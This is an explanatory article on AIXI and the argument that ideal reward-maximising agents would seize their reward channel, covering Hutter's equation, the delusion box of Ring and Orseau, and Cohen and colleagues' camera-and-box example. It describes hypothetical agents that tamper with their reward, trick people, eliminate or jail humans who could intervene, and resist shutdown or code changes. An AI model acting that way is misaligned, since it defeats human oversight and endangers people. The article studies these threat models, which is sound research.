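# AIXI and the Argument That Reward-Maximising Agents Seize Their Reward

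## AIXI and the reward-seizure claim

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program called the agent acts on its surroundings, receives a number called the reward after each action, and tries to maximise the total reward. The ideal agent would have unlimited time and memory, start with no information about its world, and consider every computable hypothesis about that world, giving more weight to simpler ones. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) proposed AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a definition of the AI problem, which he thought nobody had yet defined well.

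The reward-seizure claim, which people first made about AIXI, is that a capable reward-maximiser would stop earning its reward in the way its designers meant. It would take over whatever delivers the reward, whether that is a sensor, a button or the person who presses the button, and then gather the means to keep it. Some who accept the claim conclude that the problem is using a reward signal at all. Others reply that an agent with infinite computing power is a poor guide to any machine that engineers could build. Both sides argue from the details of Hutter's definition of AIXI.

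### Actions, percepts and hypotheses

Hutter divides time into cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera frame) and a reward. The agent's only information is its history, the list of all actions and percepts so far. Hutter has in mind inputs as rich as video, so a lifetime is far too short for every possible percept to occur. Standard reinforcement-learning methods assume that situations recur or resemble each other in some known way. AIXI treats each complete history as a new situation, so it doesn't need this assumption.

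The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the human trainers. Hutter says this is why reward flows only from the environment to the agent: people will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The mathematics leaves out how the reward is delivered, but in a real installation it travels along a physical path, perhaps from a judge through a keyboard and a cable to a memory cell. This whole path is the reward channel. The agent has no physical existence in the model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to a person playing a video game, who interacts with the game only through the screen and the controller.

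If the agent knew how its environment worked, choosing actions would only require planning, and Hutter considers that case unremarkable. The hard case is an unknown environment. AIXI handles it with hypotheses about the environment, each of which is a computer program that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. One program might simulate a chessboard and an opponent, and another a room in which a trainer watches and presses a button. The collection contains every such program for a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), so it covers every computable world.

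Shorter programs get more weight, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. Ray Solomonoff, who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s, gave a program of length L bits the weight 2<sup>−L</sup>. This weighting is called the universal prior. The weight is the chance of producing that particular program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, which is 1/8 for a 3-bit program and 1/32 for a 5-bit program. The universal prior is a mathematical form of Occam's razor because simpler hypotheses start with more weight, though every hypothesis starts with some.

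When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have printed something else and keeps the relative weights of the rest. The remaining programs form a Bayesian mixture, which the agent uses as its model of the world. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a weighted mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

Solomonoff proved that such a mixture learns quickly when it only has to predict. The squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones, summed over all future time, have an expected total below roughly 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source, give or take a constant. Because this total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero. Hutter extends the result to an agent that acts, but only for the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. The mixture can stay wrong forever about actions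 it never tries.

### The AIXI equation

In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant, the action that AIXI takes in cycle k is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, m is the last cycle that counts, U is the universal Turing machine, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The formula is easiest to read starting from the right.

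The final sum gives the weight of one possible course of events by adding up the weights of all programs that print exactly the percepts o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub> in response to the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong contributes nothing. This is how AIXI learns, and the definition contains no separate learning rule.

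The square bracket contains the reward that this course of events would bring from now until cycle m. It excludes past rewards because no action can change them.

Maxima and sums alternate to the left of the bracket. Each sum averages over the possible next percepts, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts received by then. They alternate because the agent chooses each action only after seeing the previous percept. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax and picture it as a tree. With two actions and four possible percepts, one cycle has eight branches, and ten cycles have more than a billion. AIXI works through the entire tree, takes the best first action, receives a percept, and starts again.

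No term in the equation stands for the task. Whatever the designers want has to reach the agent as r.

### A worked example

Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, and that one cycle remains. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their sum, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can pull one of two levers.

| | Reward under the 3-bit program (probability 0.8) | Reward under the 5-bit program (probability 0.2) | Expected reward |
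|---|---|---|---|
| Lever A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Lever B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 |

AIXI pulls lever B, even though B is the worse lever in the world it rates four times as likely as the other. The equation omits the division by 5/32, but this doesn't change the choice, since the raw totals are 0.08125 for B and 0.078125 for A.

When more than one cycle remains, the agent may choose an action for the information it gives. An agent's horizon is the number of future cycles whose reward it counts. If B's reward under the 3-bit program is lowered from 0.4 to 0.3, B is worth 0.44 with one cycle left, and the agent pulls A. With two cycles left, the agent pulls B first. If B gives 1, the agent pulls it again and collects 2 in all. If B gives 0.3, the 5-bit program is ruled out, and the agent switches to A and collects 0.8 in all. The expected total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04, against 1.00 for pulling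 A twice. Pulling A first would reveal nothing, since A gives the same reward under both programs. The longer horizon is enough to make the agent try B, without any built-in bonus for curiosity.

Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition. One can fix a lifetime, give later rewards less and less weight, or let the horizon grow with the agent's age, since people seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived. An infinite horizon can make the agent perform badly, though it looks like the neutral option. Hutter imagines an agent that earns nothing while it works and can take l days of paid holiday after √l consecutive days of work. If it lives 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. If it lives forever, it always gains by working a little longer first, so it never takes the holiday and earns nothing.

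### The best agent, which no computer can run

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains the narrow sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent obtains a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any single environment, another agent may do better.

Hutter uses a pair of worlds to show that no agent can be guaranteed to do well in every environment. In one world, taking action 1 in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, and taking action 0 brings no reward for ever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in will get no reward in one of them, whichever action it takes. Hutter therefore makes the weaker claim that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as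 well in every environment and strictly better in one. The stronger claim, that AIXI does best on average, is partly circular because the prior that defines the agent also defines the average. Hutter describes one way of defending AIXI as "optimality by construction". The weights in the prior also depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. The difference is a constant in theory, though Genewein and colleagues grant that it may matter in practice.

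No computer can run AIXI. The sum includes infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing their next percept, and no general method can distinguish these from slow programs. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one as it matches the history. The estimate rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell at any point how much is left to add, so the ranking of two actions may still change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is also at a harder level of incomputability than the environments it considers. Hutter defined a computable variant that limits program length and running time, but its computing time doubles with every bit added to the length limit.

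Theorists still use AIXI as an upper limit. Wyeth and Hutter say it was originally meant as a "formal gold standard" for artificial general intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues place it at the end of a continuum that increasingly capable machines could approach. They tentatively compare it with thermodynamics, which does not tell engineers how to build an engine.

AIXI is useful to the argument about reward for a more specific reason. It never forgets, never runs out of computing time, and has no training that could have gone wrong, so if it would seize its reward channel, the cause must be reward maximisation, the prior or the horizon. The inference from AIXI to more limited agents is weaker, because what is true of an ideal agent may not be true of one far less capable. Genewein and colleagues concede that the gap between AIXI and present AI practice is large.

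### The claim in four steps

The reward-seizure claim is a chain, and any one link can break while the others hold.

1. Influence: some of the actions open to the agent change what the reward channel delivers by a route other than doing the task.
2. Knowledge: as the history grows, the mixture comes to give substantial weight to programs in which those actions raise the reward.
3. Preference: the expected total reward from using that route is larger than the expected total from doing the task, so the maximum in the equation falls on it.
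4. Defence: once it controls the channel, the agent expects more reward from stopping anyone who might take the channel back, and from gathering resources for that purpose, than from anything else it could do.

"Knowledge" here means weight in the mixture, and "preference" means a larger expected sum. Neither word implies that the agent feels anything.

Whether an agent can influence its reward channel depends on how it is set up. An agent that can only send chess moves to a sealed machine may have no action that does this, while an agent that talks to the person who scores it almost certainly does. The delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts, gives the agent this influence by assumption. Whether the agent knows what such an action would do is harder to settle. During honest training, many programs match every reward so far but give different predictions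 of what would happen if the agent touched the reward cable, and the convergence result does not cover actions that the agent never takes.

Given the other two conditions, whether the agent prefers seizure is a matter of arithmetic and depends mostly on the horizon. Suppose the task yields a reward of 0.5 per cycle, while seizing the channel takes five cycles without reward and then yields 1 per cycle. Over ten cycles, both plans yield 5. Over twenty, seizure yields 15 and the task 10. Over a thousand, seizure yields 995 and the task 500.

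Hutter himself raised the problem briefly near the end of his exposition. He writes that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, and he calls this a general sociological problem that is not specific to AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He predicts that it will probably resist because hacking is unlikely to improve its long-term survival, and he compares it to the many people who stay away from hard drugs.

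That prediction casts doubt on the preference step, but it relies on an assumption that is not in the equation. Survival has no term of its own there and matters only because an agent that has stopped working collects no more reward. The comparison with drugs fits a case in which hacking wrecks the machine and cuts off its reward early. An agent that could hold the channel at its maximum and also keep itself running would lose nothing by hacking. Shortly before this passage, Hutter mentions as a useful property that a robot with failing hardware gets less reward, so a robot that maximises reward will also maintain itself. The same incentive applies to protecting the wiring that carries the reward, which is the defence step.

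### Seizure and idleness

Wireheading means getting reward by manipulating how it is measured or delivered, without doing the task. Reward seizure is wireheading in which the agent also defends its control of the reward. In a familiar picture of wireheading, by contrast, the agent sets its reward to the maximum and then sits still, useless and harmless.

Hutter's rewards have an upper bound, so an agent that already receives the maximum cannot raise the reward of any single cycle, but it can raise the probability that the maximum continues. Suppose the maximum is 1 per cycle, and in each cycle there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone cuts the channel, after which the reward is always zero. Over a thousand cycles the agent can expect a total of about 99. If some precaution lowers the risk to 1 in 1,000, the expected total is about 632, so an agent with this horizon would give up hundreds of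 cycles of reward to take the precaution. With a horizon of ten cycles, the totals are 9.5 and 9.9, and the precaution is not worth giving up even one cycle of reward.

An agent with a short horizon, or one that sees no threat it could reduce, may therefore wirehead and do nothing more. All its actions then have equal value, and Hutter suggests breaking ties by taking the action that comes first in alphabetical order. An exact tie is improbable for AIXI, because the universal prior gives some weight to every program that fits the history. These include programs in which a trainer pulls out the cable, and programs in which the trainer does so only because the agent has started to barricade the door. Whether the agent sits still or acts depends on how much weight each kind of program has.

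## The delusion box argument

An agent has to gain control of its reward channel before it can sit idle and collect reward or defend that reward from interference. The argument that AIXI would try to gain this control starts from its goal, which is to maximise a number in its own percepts. If cleaning the floor and rewiring the keyboard would produce the same numbers, AIXI values them equally.

Many reinforcement learners share this property, but AIXI was the easiest to criticise because its definition is complete. When a design is informal, its inventor can answer any criticism by saying that some part not yet described will deal with it.

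### Robots, a counter and a brick

In April 2002, Hutter asked an internet mailing list to discuss his theory, and the cryptographer Wei Dai replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (2002). Dai pointed out that Hutter's model puts the agent's real goals inside the environment, which has to judge the agent's decisions and reward them. He argued that unless the judging part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards without accomplishing anything real. He gave drug abusers as an example, and added that assuming a sufficiently clever judge only moves the problem elsewhere.

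Dai's remedy was to move the evaluation from the environment into the agent. The agent's goals would then have to concern the state of the environment, not just the information the agent receives. Otherwise, he wrote, nobody could explain why people care about what happens after they die. He expected this to be very difficult, because theorists knew little about the internal states of arbitrary programs. Later proposals by Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard also put the evaluation inside the agent. Dai has since said that Hutter did not reply to his message. Hutter addressed the subject in his 2003 exposition and drew the opposite lesson from drugs, since most people avoid them.

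The argument came up again in October 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, were discussing the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected utility (the average score it can expect under its own measure of success). Dai said that someone might define that measure carelessly, and that he did not see how anyone could define it safely for a general AI. He called this a problem "inherited from AIXI". Yudkowsky (2004) agreed in his reply, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, that this was the entire problem of Friendly AI, his name for AI that is reliably good for people.

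A month later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Structure of AI*, listed two faults in AIXI. AIXI cannot model how hitting itself over the head with a hammer would affect its own thinking, and its reward channel is "riveted to the input channel". He predicted that a real AIXI would commit suicide, and that if it didn't, it would kill you. The suicide follows from the first fault and the killing from the second, but he derived neither in the message.

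In *Technical definitions of FAI*, written in January 2005, Yudkowsky (2005) explained that proving an AI will keep some property is only useful if the property is well chosen. Suppose that someone builds a self-improving version of AIXI and proves that it will always maximise its reward channel. The AI might change what "reward channel" refers to, from a big green button to an internal counter that it can easily increase, and the proof would still hold. Yudkowsky then made the reward-seizure claim that, even if everything worked exactly as Hutter specified, AIXI would "rewrite its future light cone", meaning everything its actions could ever reach, to make it as probable as possible that the reward stays at its maximum. It would give no weight to anything else, including human lives.

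Only the second case, in which the agent rewrites its light cone, is a prediction about AIXI, because that agent keeps the goal it was given. The agent with the counter has changed the definition of its goal. AIXI cannot do this because its equation is fixed and is outside the world it acts on.

A fuller story appears in a blog post, *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), about AIXI-tl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. The post assumes that the agent's body is indestructible, that its horizon is extremely long, and that it can work out the laws of its world and its own place in it by observation. A civilisation builds this agent by mistake while trying to build a friendly AI. Once people read its output, it tricks them into building a self-maintaining army of robots that hold down the reward button. It then jails or eliminates the people so that they can't dismantle the robots.

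The author also assigns illustrative values to the agent's options. The plan just described is worth 1, and a milder plan, in which the agent seizes control and builds the robots but leaves people reasonable freedom, is worth 0.999. The agent therefore chooses the harsher plan for a gain of one part in a thousand. But the agent may think it could be living in a simulation, run by a friendly AI that will cut off all reward if the agent mistreats people. If it gives this a probability above 1 in 1,000, the milder plan has the higher expected reward. So a maximiser can do great harm for a very small gain, and a small probability of punishment can be enough to stop it.

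Dai later recalled a talk in which Roko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, said that AIXI would get rid of all the humans and put a brick on the reward button. The brick would keep the reward coming, and AIXI would get rid of the humans only because they could lift it off. Yudkowsky once wrote that Hutter had come to accept a similar conclusion, but Hutter denied ever having said so and regarded the questions as mainly open.

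All these writers predicted that the agent would take control, but none worked out how confident it must be that tampering will succeed before tampering becomes its best choice.

### The box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, answered that question for a family of agents patterned on AIXI. They begin with a familiar failure: a designer who wants a robot to explore may reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot soon learns that turning in circles is optimal. That robot still gets its reward under the designer's rule. Ring and Orseau are concerned with an agent that bypasses the rule, for instance by reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

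The delusion box stands for any mechanism with which an agent can directly alter its own input. To model it, Ring and Orseau divide the agent's environment into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, such as the room, the trainer and the scoring rule. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and everything the inner environment sends to the agent passes through it. In each cycle t,

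$$a_t=\langle d_t,\;a^e_t\rangle,\qquad o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent's action a<sub>t</sub> has two parts. The first, a<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>, goes to the inner environment and does whatever actions normally do there. The second, d<sub>t</sub>, is a program that the agent writes and the box runs. The inner environment produces an observation o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>, and the program converts it into the observation o<sub>t</sub> that the agent receives. Ring and Orseau use "observation" for the whole percept, including the reward. At the start, the box runs a program that passes everything through unchanged.

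Suppose a cleaning robot is in a dirty room, and the inner environment sends a camera picture of the dirt and a reward of 0.2. If the robot leaves the box alone, it receives both unchanged. If it sends the program "keep the picture and replace the reward with 1", it still receives an accurate picture of the dirty room, but with the highest possible reward.

A cleverer judge would have helped against the weakness that Dai described, but it does not help here. Even if the judge in the inner environment is perfectly wise and impossible to deceive, the box alters the score after the judge has given it. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to the program in the box, so the judge cannot penalise the agent for what it wrote there. They assume this for simplicity, and to stress how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

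### When a reward-maximiser uses the box

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Some programs in its mixture describe worlds with a box, and others worlds without one. Let P(DB) be the total probability the agent assigns to worlds with a box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and r̄ is the average reward per cycle that the agent expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone.

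Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, it receives 1 in every cycle. If the box doesn't exist, it receives at least 0. The value of trying, as an average per cycle, is therefore at least

$$v_{\text{yes}}\;\ge\;P(DB)\cdot 1$$

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it receives r̄. If the box doesn't exist, it receives at most 1. The value of not trying is therefore at most

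$$v_{\text{no}}\;\le\;P(DB)\cdot\bar r+(1-P(DB))\cdot 1\;=\;1-P(DB)\,(1-\bar r)$$

The agent is certain to use the box once the lowest possible value of trying exceeds the highest possible value of not trying, that is, once P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄). Collecting the terms in P(DB) on the left gives P(DB)(2 − r̄) > 1, and so

$$P(DB)\;>\;\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

| Expected reward without the box (r̄) | 2 − r̄ | The agent is certain to use the box once P(DB) exceeds |
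|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.91 |

An agent that gets no reward without the delusion box will use it once it thinks the box more likely than not to exist. An agent that already gets a reward of 0.9 per cycle has less to gain, so the argument requires it to be more confident that the box exists. If the agent already gets the maximum reward, the probability threshold is 1 and the box offers nothing extra.

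The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" the point at which P(DB) passes the threshold. The derivation makes two unlikely assumptions that are as unfavourable to the box as possible. It assumes that the agent gets no reward if it tries to use a box that isn't there, and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum reward.

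A more general version replaces these two extremes with variables. In a world without a box, let y be the average reward for honest work and x the average reward after a failed attempt to use a box. The agent then prefers to try when

$$\frac{P(DB)}{1-P(DB)}\;>\;\frac{y-x}{1-\bar r}$$

The left side is the odds that a box exists. The right side is the loss from a failed attempt divided by the gain from a successful one. Setting y to 1 and x to 0 gives Ring and Orseau's threshold again.

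Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 per cycle whether or not there is a box, that the horizon is a hundred cycles, and that a failed attempt loses the agent one cycle's reward. Success gains the agent 50 and failure loses it 0.5, so it tries the box if the odds of success are better than 1 to 100, a probability of about 0.01. Ring and Orseau's condition requires 0.67. If honest work earns 0.9, the required probability is about 0.08 instead of 0.91. But if the designers respond to a failed attempt by permanently cutting off all reward, an agent that earns 0.5 needs a probability above 0.5, and an agent that earns 0.9 needs one above 0.9. A high reward for honest work is therefore a strong deterrent only if a failed attempt would also lose the agent most of that reward.

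Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel Machine's design would not stop an agent from using the box. The machine makes a change only if it can prove that the change raises expected utility, and for a reward-maximiser with a box, using the box does raise it. Dai's 2004 worry about a carelessly defined utility function therefore applies, since the proofs guarantee only that the machine pursues whatever utility function it has.

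### Four agents with a box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents to find out whether the problem is specific to reward. All four learn and plan as AIXI does, but they differ in their utility function, which gives every history a score, and in how much weight they give to each future cycle.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The rewards in its percepts | Yes | The box can deliver a reward of 1 in every cycle |
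| Goal-seeking | The chance that its percepts soon pass a fixed test | Yes | The box can produce the passing percepts sooner than honest work can |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of percepts it predicts correctly | Yes | The box can produce a sequence that is perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the hypotheses it has ruled out | Not consistently | The output of its own program tells it nothing new about the world |

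The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. It scores 1 when its goal is achieved, judged only by its percepts, and the score's value halves with every cycle of delay. Suppose its goal is to see a finished wall through its camera. If it can use the delusion box to fake the required pictures in 3 cycles and would need 10 cycles to build the wall, the fake is worth 2<sup>−3</sup> and the wall 2<sup>−10</sup>. The agent uses the box if it assigns a probability above 2<sup>−7</sup>, or 1 in 128, to the box working. In general, if the fake takes f cycles and the honest route takes h, the threshold is 2<sup>f−h</sup>, so every cycle the fake saves halves the confidence the agent needs. If faking takes as long as building, this argument gives the agent no reason to cheat.

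For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau rely on a property of Solomonoff's method. A predictor that initially gives a world weight w makes roughly log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) errors before it has learned that world, because each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. Together, the worlds that contain some box have more weight than the one true world. If their total weight is 1/1,024 and the true world's is 2<sup>−1000</sup>, the agent makes about 10 errors before it is convinced that a box exists and about 1,000 before it has learned in detail how its world works. Once worlds with a box have more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to produce something trivial to predict, such as endless zeros, and makes no more errors.

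In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard considers how closely these cases match the experiment from which wireheading takes its name. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its own brain. Hibbard regards the box as a precise analogy for a reinforcement learner, because the agent's action raises its own reward signal. The analogy is less exact for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have no reward signal, but they fail for a closely related reason, since they score themselves on percepts that the box controls. Removing the reward signal therefore does not solve the problem if the new goal is still a function of the agent's input.

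The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving accurate information about the world. Ring and Orseau compare them with human drug users. The reward-seeking agent only needs to replace its reward, which is a single number. It still receives accurate information and can reason as well as before, so the word "delusion" hardly fits it. It can also still notice a threat to the box and respond. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code, this agent comes to behave like one whose only task is to survive.

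### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to reduce the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit its history, as measured at one distant future cycle. It gains most from unexpected percepts, which makes it nearly the opposite of the prediction-seeking agent. It gains little from the box because it already knows what any program it sends there will do, so the output cannot help it distinguish between inner environments. With the weights used above, an agent that always uses the box can never bring the remaining weight below 1/1,024, the total for all worlds with a box. An agent that looks at the inner environment can bring it down towards 2<sup>−1000</sup>, the weight of the true world alone.

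Ring and Orseau make a narrower claim about the knowledge-seeker than about the other agents. They say that an idealised knowledge-seeker that already knows the true environment will not "consistently" use the box, which allows for occasional use. They expect a knowledge-seeker that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. But its utility function does not include tasks, so it is poorly suited to anyone who wants a particular job done. It will clean a floor, for example, only if cleaning is informative. Ring and Orseau also accept that, although the agent never deceives itself, it has a reason to stop people from changing its code, because an altered agent might no longer choose informative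 actions.

### From statements to theorems

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because most of them are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. Still, the argument about the reward-maximiser is hard to dispute given its assumptions. An agent that maximises expected reward, and is confident that a free and reliable device will give it the maximum reward, will use the device. The inequality holds for any prior that makes P(DB) high enough, so it does not depend on the simplicity prior.

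The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Ring and Orseau give the agent influence over its percepts by including the box in the model. They argue that any real-world agent will probably have a great deal of control over its surroundings, especially its own input. This is plausible for a robot that can reach its own wiring, but much less so for an agent that can only output chess moves. The box is also more convenient than any real form of tampering because it works immediately, uses no resources, never breaks, and leaves no trace that the inner environment could detect. A real agent might have to spend many cycles on the attempt and risk discovery, so the terms for the losses from failure in the general inequality would be larger.

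The agent's knowledge of the box is also an assumption. Ring and Orseau state in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment, so P(DB) is "as high as needed". Doing its task without using the box would not raise P(DB) that far, because a box that passes everything through unchanged does not affect the percepts. The agent would have to try something that reveals the box, or infer that it exists from what it has learned about how such machines work. In the same paper, Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that the agent would try such a thing. They argue that an agent whose only aim is survival will permanently stop exploring in some environments, using a method of proof that Orseau had earlier applied to AIXI.

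## The argument that rewards cannot show what they stand for

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent had already learned that it could alter its own input. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to do without that assumption. They argue that an agent that has never tampered with its reward would still have reason to suspect that tampering works, and would usually have an easy way to find out. Hutter had predicted in 2003 that AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward, but the 2022 paper concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably hack it if six assumptions hold.

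### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

In the main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen explains why he dislikes the term "specification gaming" for the behaviour that follows. People usually illustrate that term with a video-game boat that collects bonus items instead of racing, which suggests that a more careful designer could have written a better rule, but the box example has no foolish judge or badly written scoring rule to fix.

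The designers still have to get the number into the agent. They point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits in the picture and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect this reward, because nobody can write a complete model of the real world for it. Typing in "make the world better" would help only if someone could write a program that turned the sentence into actions. Cohen has seen no convincing proposal for such a program, though he does not claim that one is impossible.

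Once the agent has a record of rewards, at least two hypotheses fit it:

- Under the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number that the box displays.
- Under the proximal hypothesis, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent and "proximal" means near to it. Cohen took the words from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about why a thought is about a distant object, such as a tree, rather than the light reaching the eye from the tree.

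If the distal hypothesis is right, the agent can raise its reward only by improving the world, so an agent sure of this hypothesis will do what its designers hoped. If the proximal hypothesis is right, showing the camera a slip of paper with "1" written on it works just as well. The camera ordinarily has a clear view of the box, and both hypotheses then predict the same reward, so even ten thousand such rewards leave the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. For AIXI, each hypothesis is a family of programs, and training with a clear view of the box never removes either family from the mixture.

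Cohen criticises earlier arguments about AI risk for overlooking the distal hypothesis and assuming that a reinforcement learner would regard its reward as a signal at its own input. He agrees with sceptics that an agent is unlikely to consider only this possibility, and his own argument starts with an agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true.

The magic box only makes the two hypotheses easy to tell apart. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person. It might conclude that the reward depends on people smiling or on the state of the camera sensor. In the second case, the agent could glue a photograph of a smiling face to the camera.

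### The six assumptions

The argument concerns an agent that plans over a long horizon in a world it has to learn about. The argument makes six assumptions, and each supports a different step.

| | Assumption in plain words | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about how its world works at least as well as people do | It considers both the distal and the proximal hypothesis |
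| 2 | It understands what information costs and what it is worth, and acts accordingly | It runs a test whenever the test is worth its cost |
| 3 | It does not start with a large bias towards the distal hypothesis | The proximal hypothesis is probable enough to be worth testing |
| 4 | A test that separates the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true | The test is worth its cost |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it | Some plan gives the agent lasting control of what the camera sees |
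| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win | People cannot stop the plan |

The first four assumptions establish the knowledge step of the four-step claim, and the last two supply the influence and defence steps. The preference step needs no separate assumption, because the agent maximises reward by definition and has a long horizon. The last two assumptions also lead to the claim that the agent would compete with people for energy to protect its camera.

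AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions because it considers every computable hypothesis and accounts for the value of information when it plans. Whether the argument applies to AIXI therefore depends on the other four, starting with how the universal prior ranks the two hypotheses by program length.

Whether a test is worth the reward given up to run it depends heavily on the agent's horizon. Cohen imagines an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Since a reward is never more than 1, the test can add at most about five billionths to the agent's expected total reward, so the agent should not run it. If the same agent cared about its next ten billion rewards, the test could add as much as 10, more than any single cycle of work could bring.

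### Holding up a "1"

Suppose the box displays 0.6. The agent writes "1" on a piece of paper and holds it between the box and the camera.

| | Reward with a clear view of the box | Reward with the paper in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Distal hypothesis predicts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Proximal hypothesis predicts | 0.6 | 1 |
| The agent receives | 0.6 | 1 |

AIXI then discards every program that would have printed 0.6, however much weight that program had beforehand. Even if the distal hypothesis began with 99 per cent of the probability, AIXI discards it because it predicted a reward that did not arrive. In their short account of the argument on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent will remember a reward that matched the camera and differed from the box, and will from then on maximise the number its camera sees.

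No test can refute the proximal hypothesis. The agent would have to receive a reward that differed from the number in the camera's view, and the wiring prevents this because the box affects the reward only through the camera. The agent can change what the camera sees while the number on the box stays the same, but a change to the box has no effect on the reward unless the camera registers it. Cohen and colleagues make the general point in terms of what the designers meant by the reward. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

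Designers who catch the agent could take the paper away and cut its reward for a week. This would teach it that being caught lowers its reward, which is compatible with the proximal hypothesis. One of the podcast's hosts suggested a cleverer lesson. During training, the designers could hold papers in front of the camera and press a button to signal that these rewards do not count. Cohen replied that a slightly longer proximal hypothesis would still fit: the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. But the distal hypothesis would stay the same length, so a series of such lessons might make the proximal one too complicated for the agent to take seriously. He does not know whether this would work and would like others to study it.

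Someone could also try to rescue the distal hypothesis after the test by adding an exception. The reward might equal the number on the box unless something blocks the view, in which case it would equal the number on the obstacle. This version fits all the data, but it gives an agent the same reason to hold up the paper as the proximal hypothesis does. If the exception covered only that one test, a second test with paper would refute it.

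The camera hypothesis also has a weakness, because the camera is not the last link in the chain. An agent that altered the output of the digit-reading program would find that its reward depended on the signal in the wire, not on what the camera saw. Each test of this kind favours the hypothesis about the later link, and the last link is the number that enters the agent's algorithm as r. The proximal hypothesis is therefore true as long as everything behind the camera works normally. One of the hosts asked why the agent would not go straight to the last link and set its own memory cell to the maximum. Cohen answered that an agent that did only this would expect its operators to switch it off soon, so it would still have to secure the computer.

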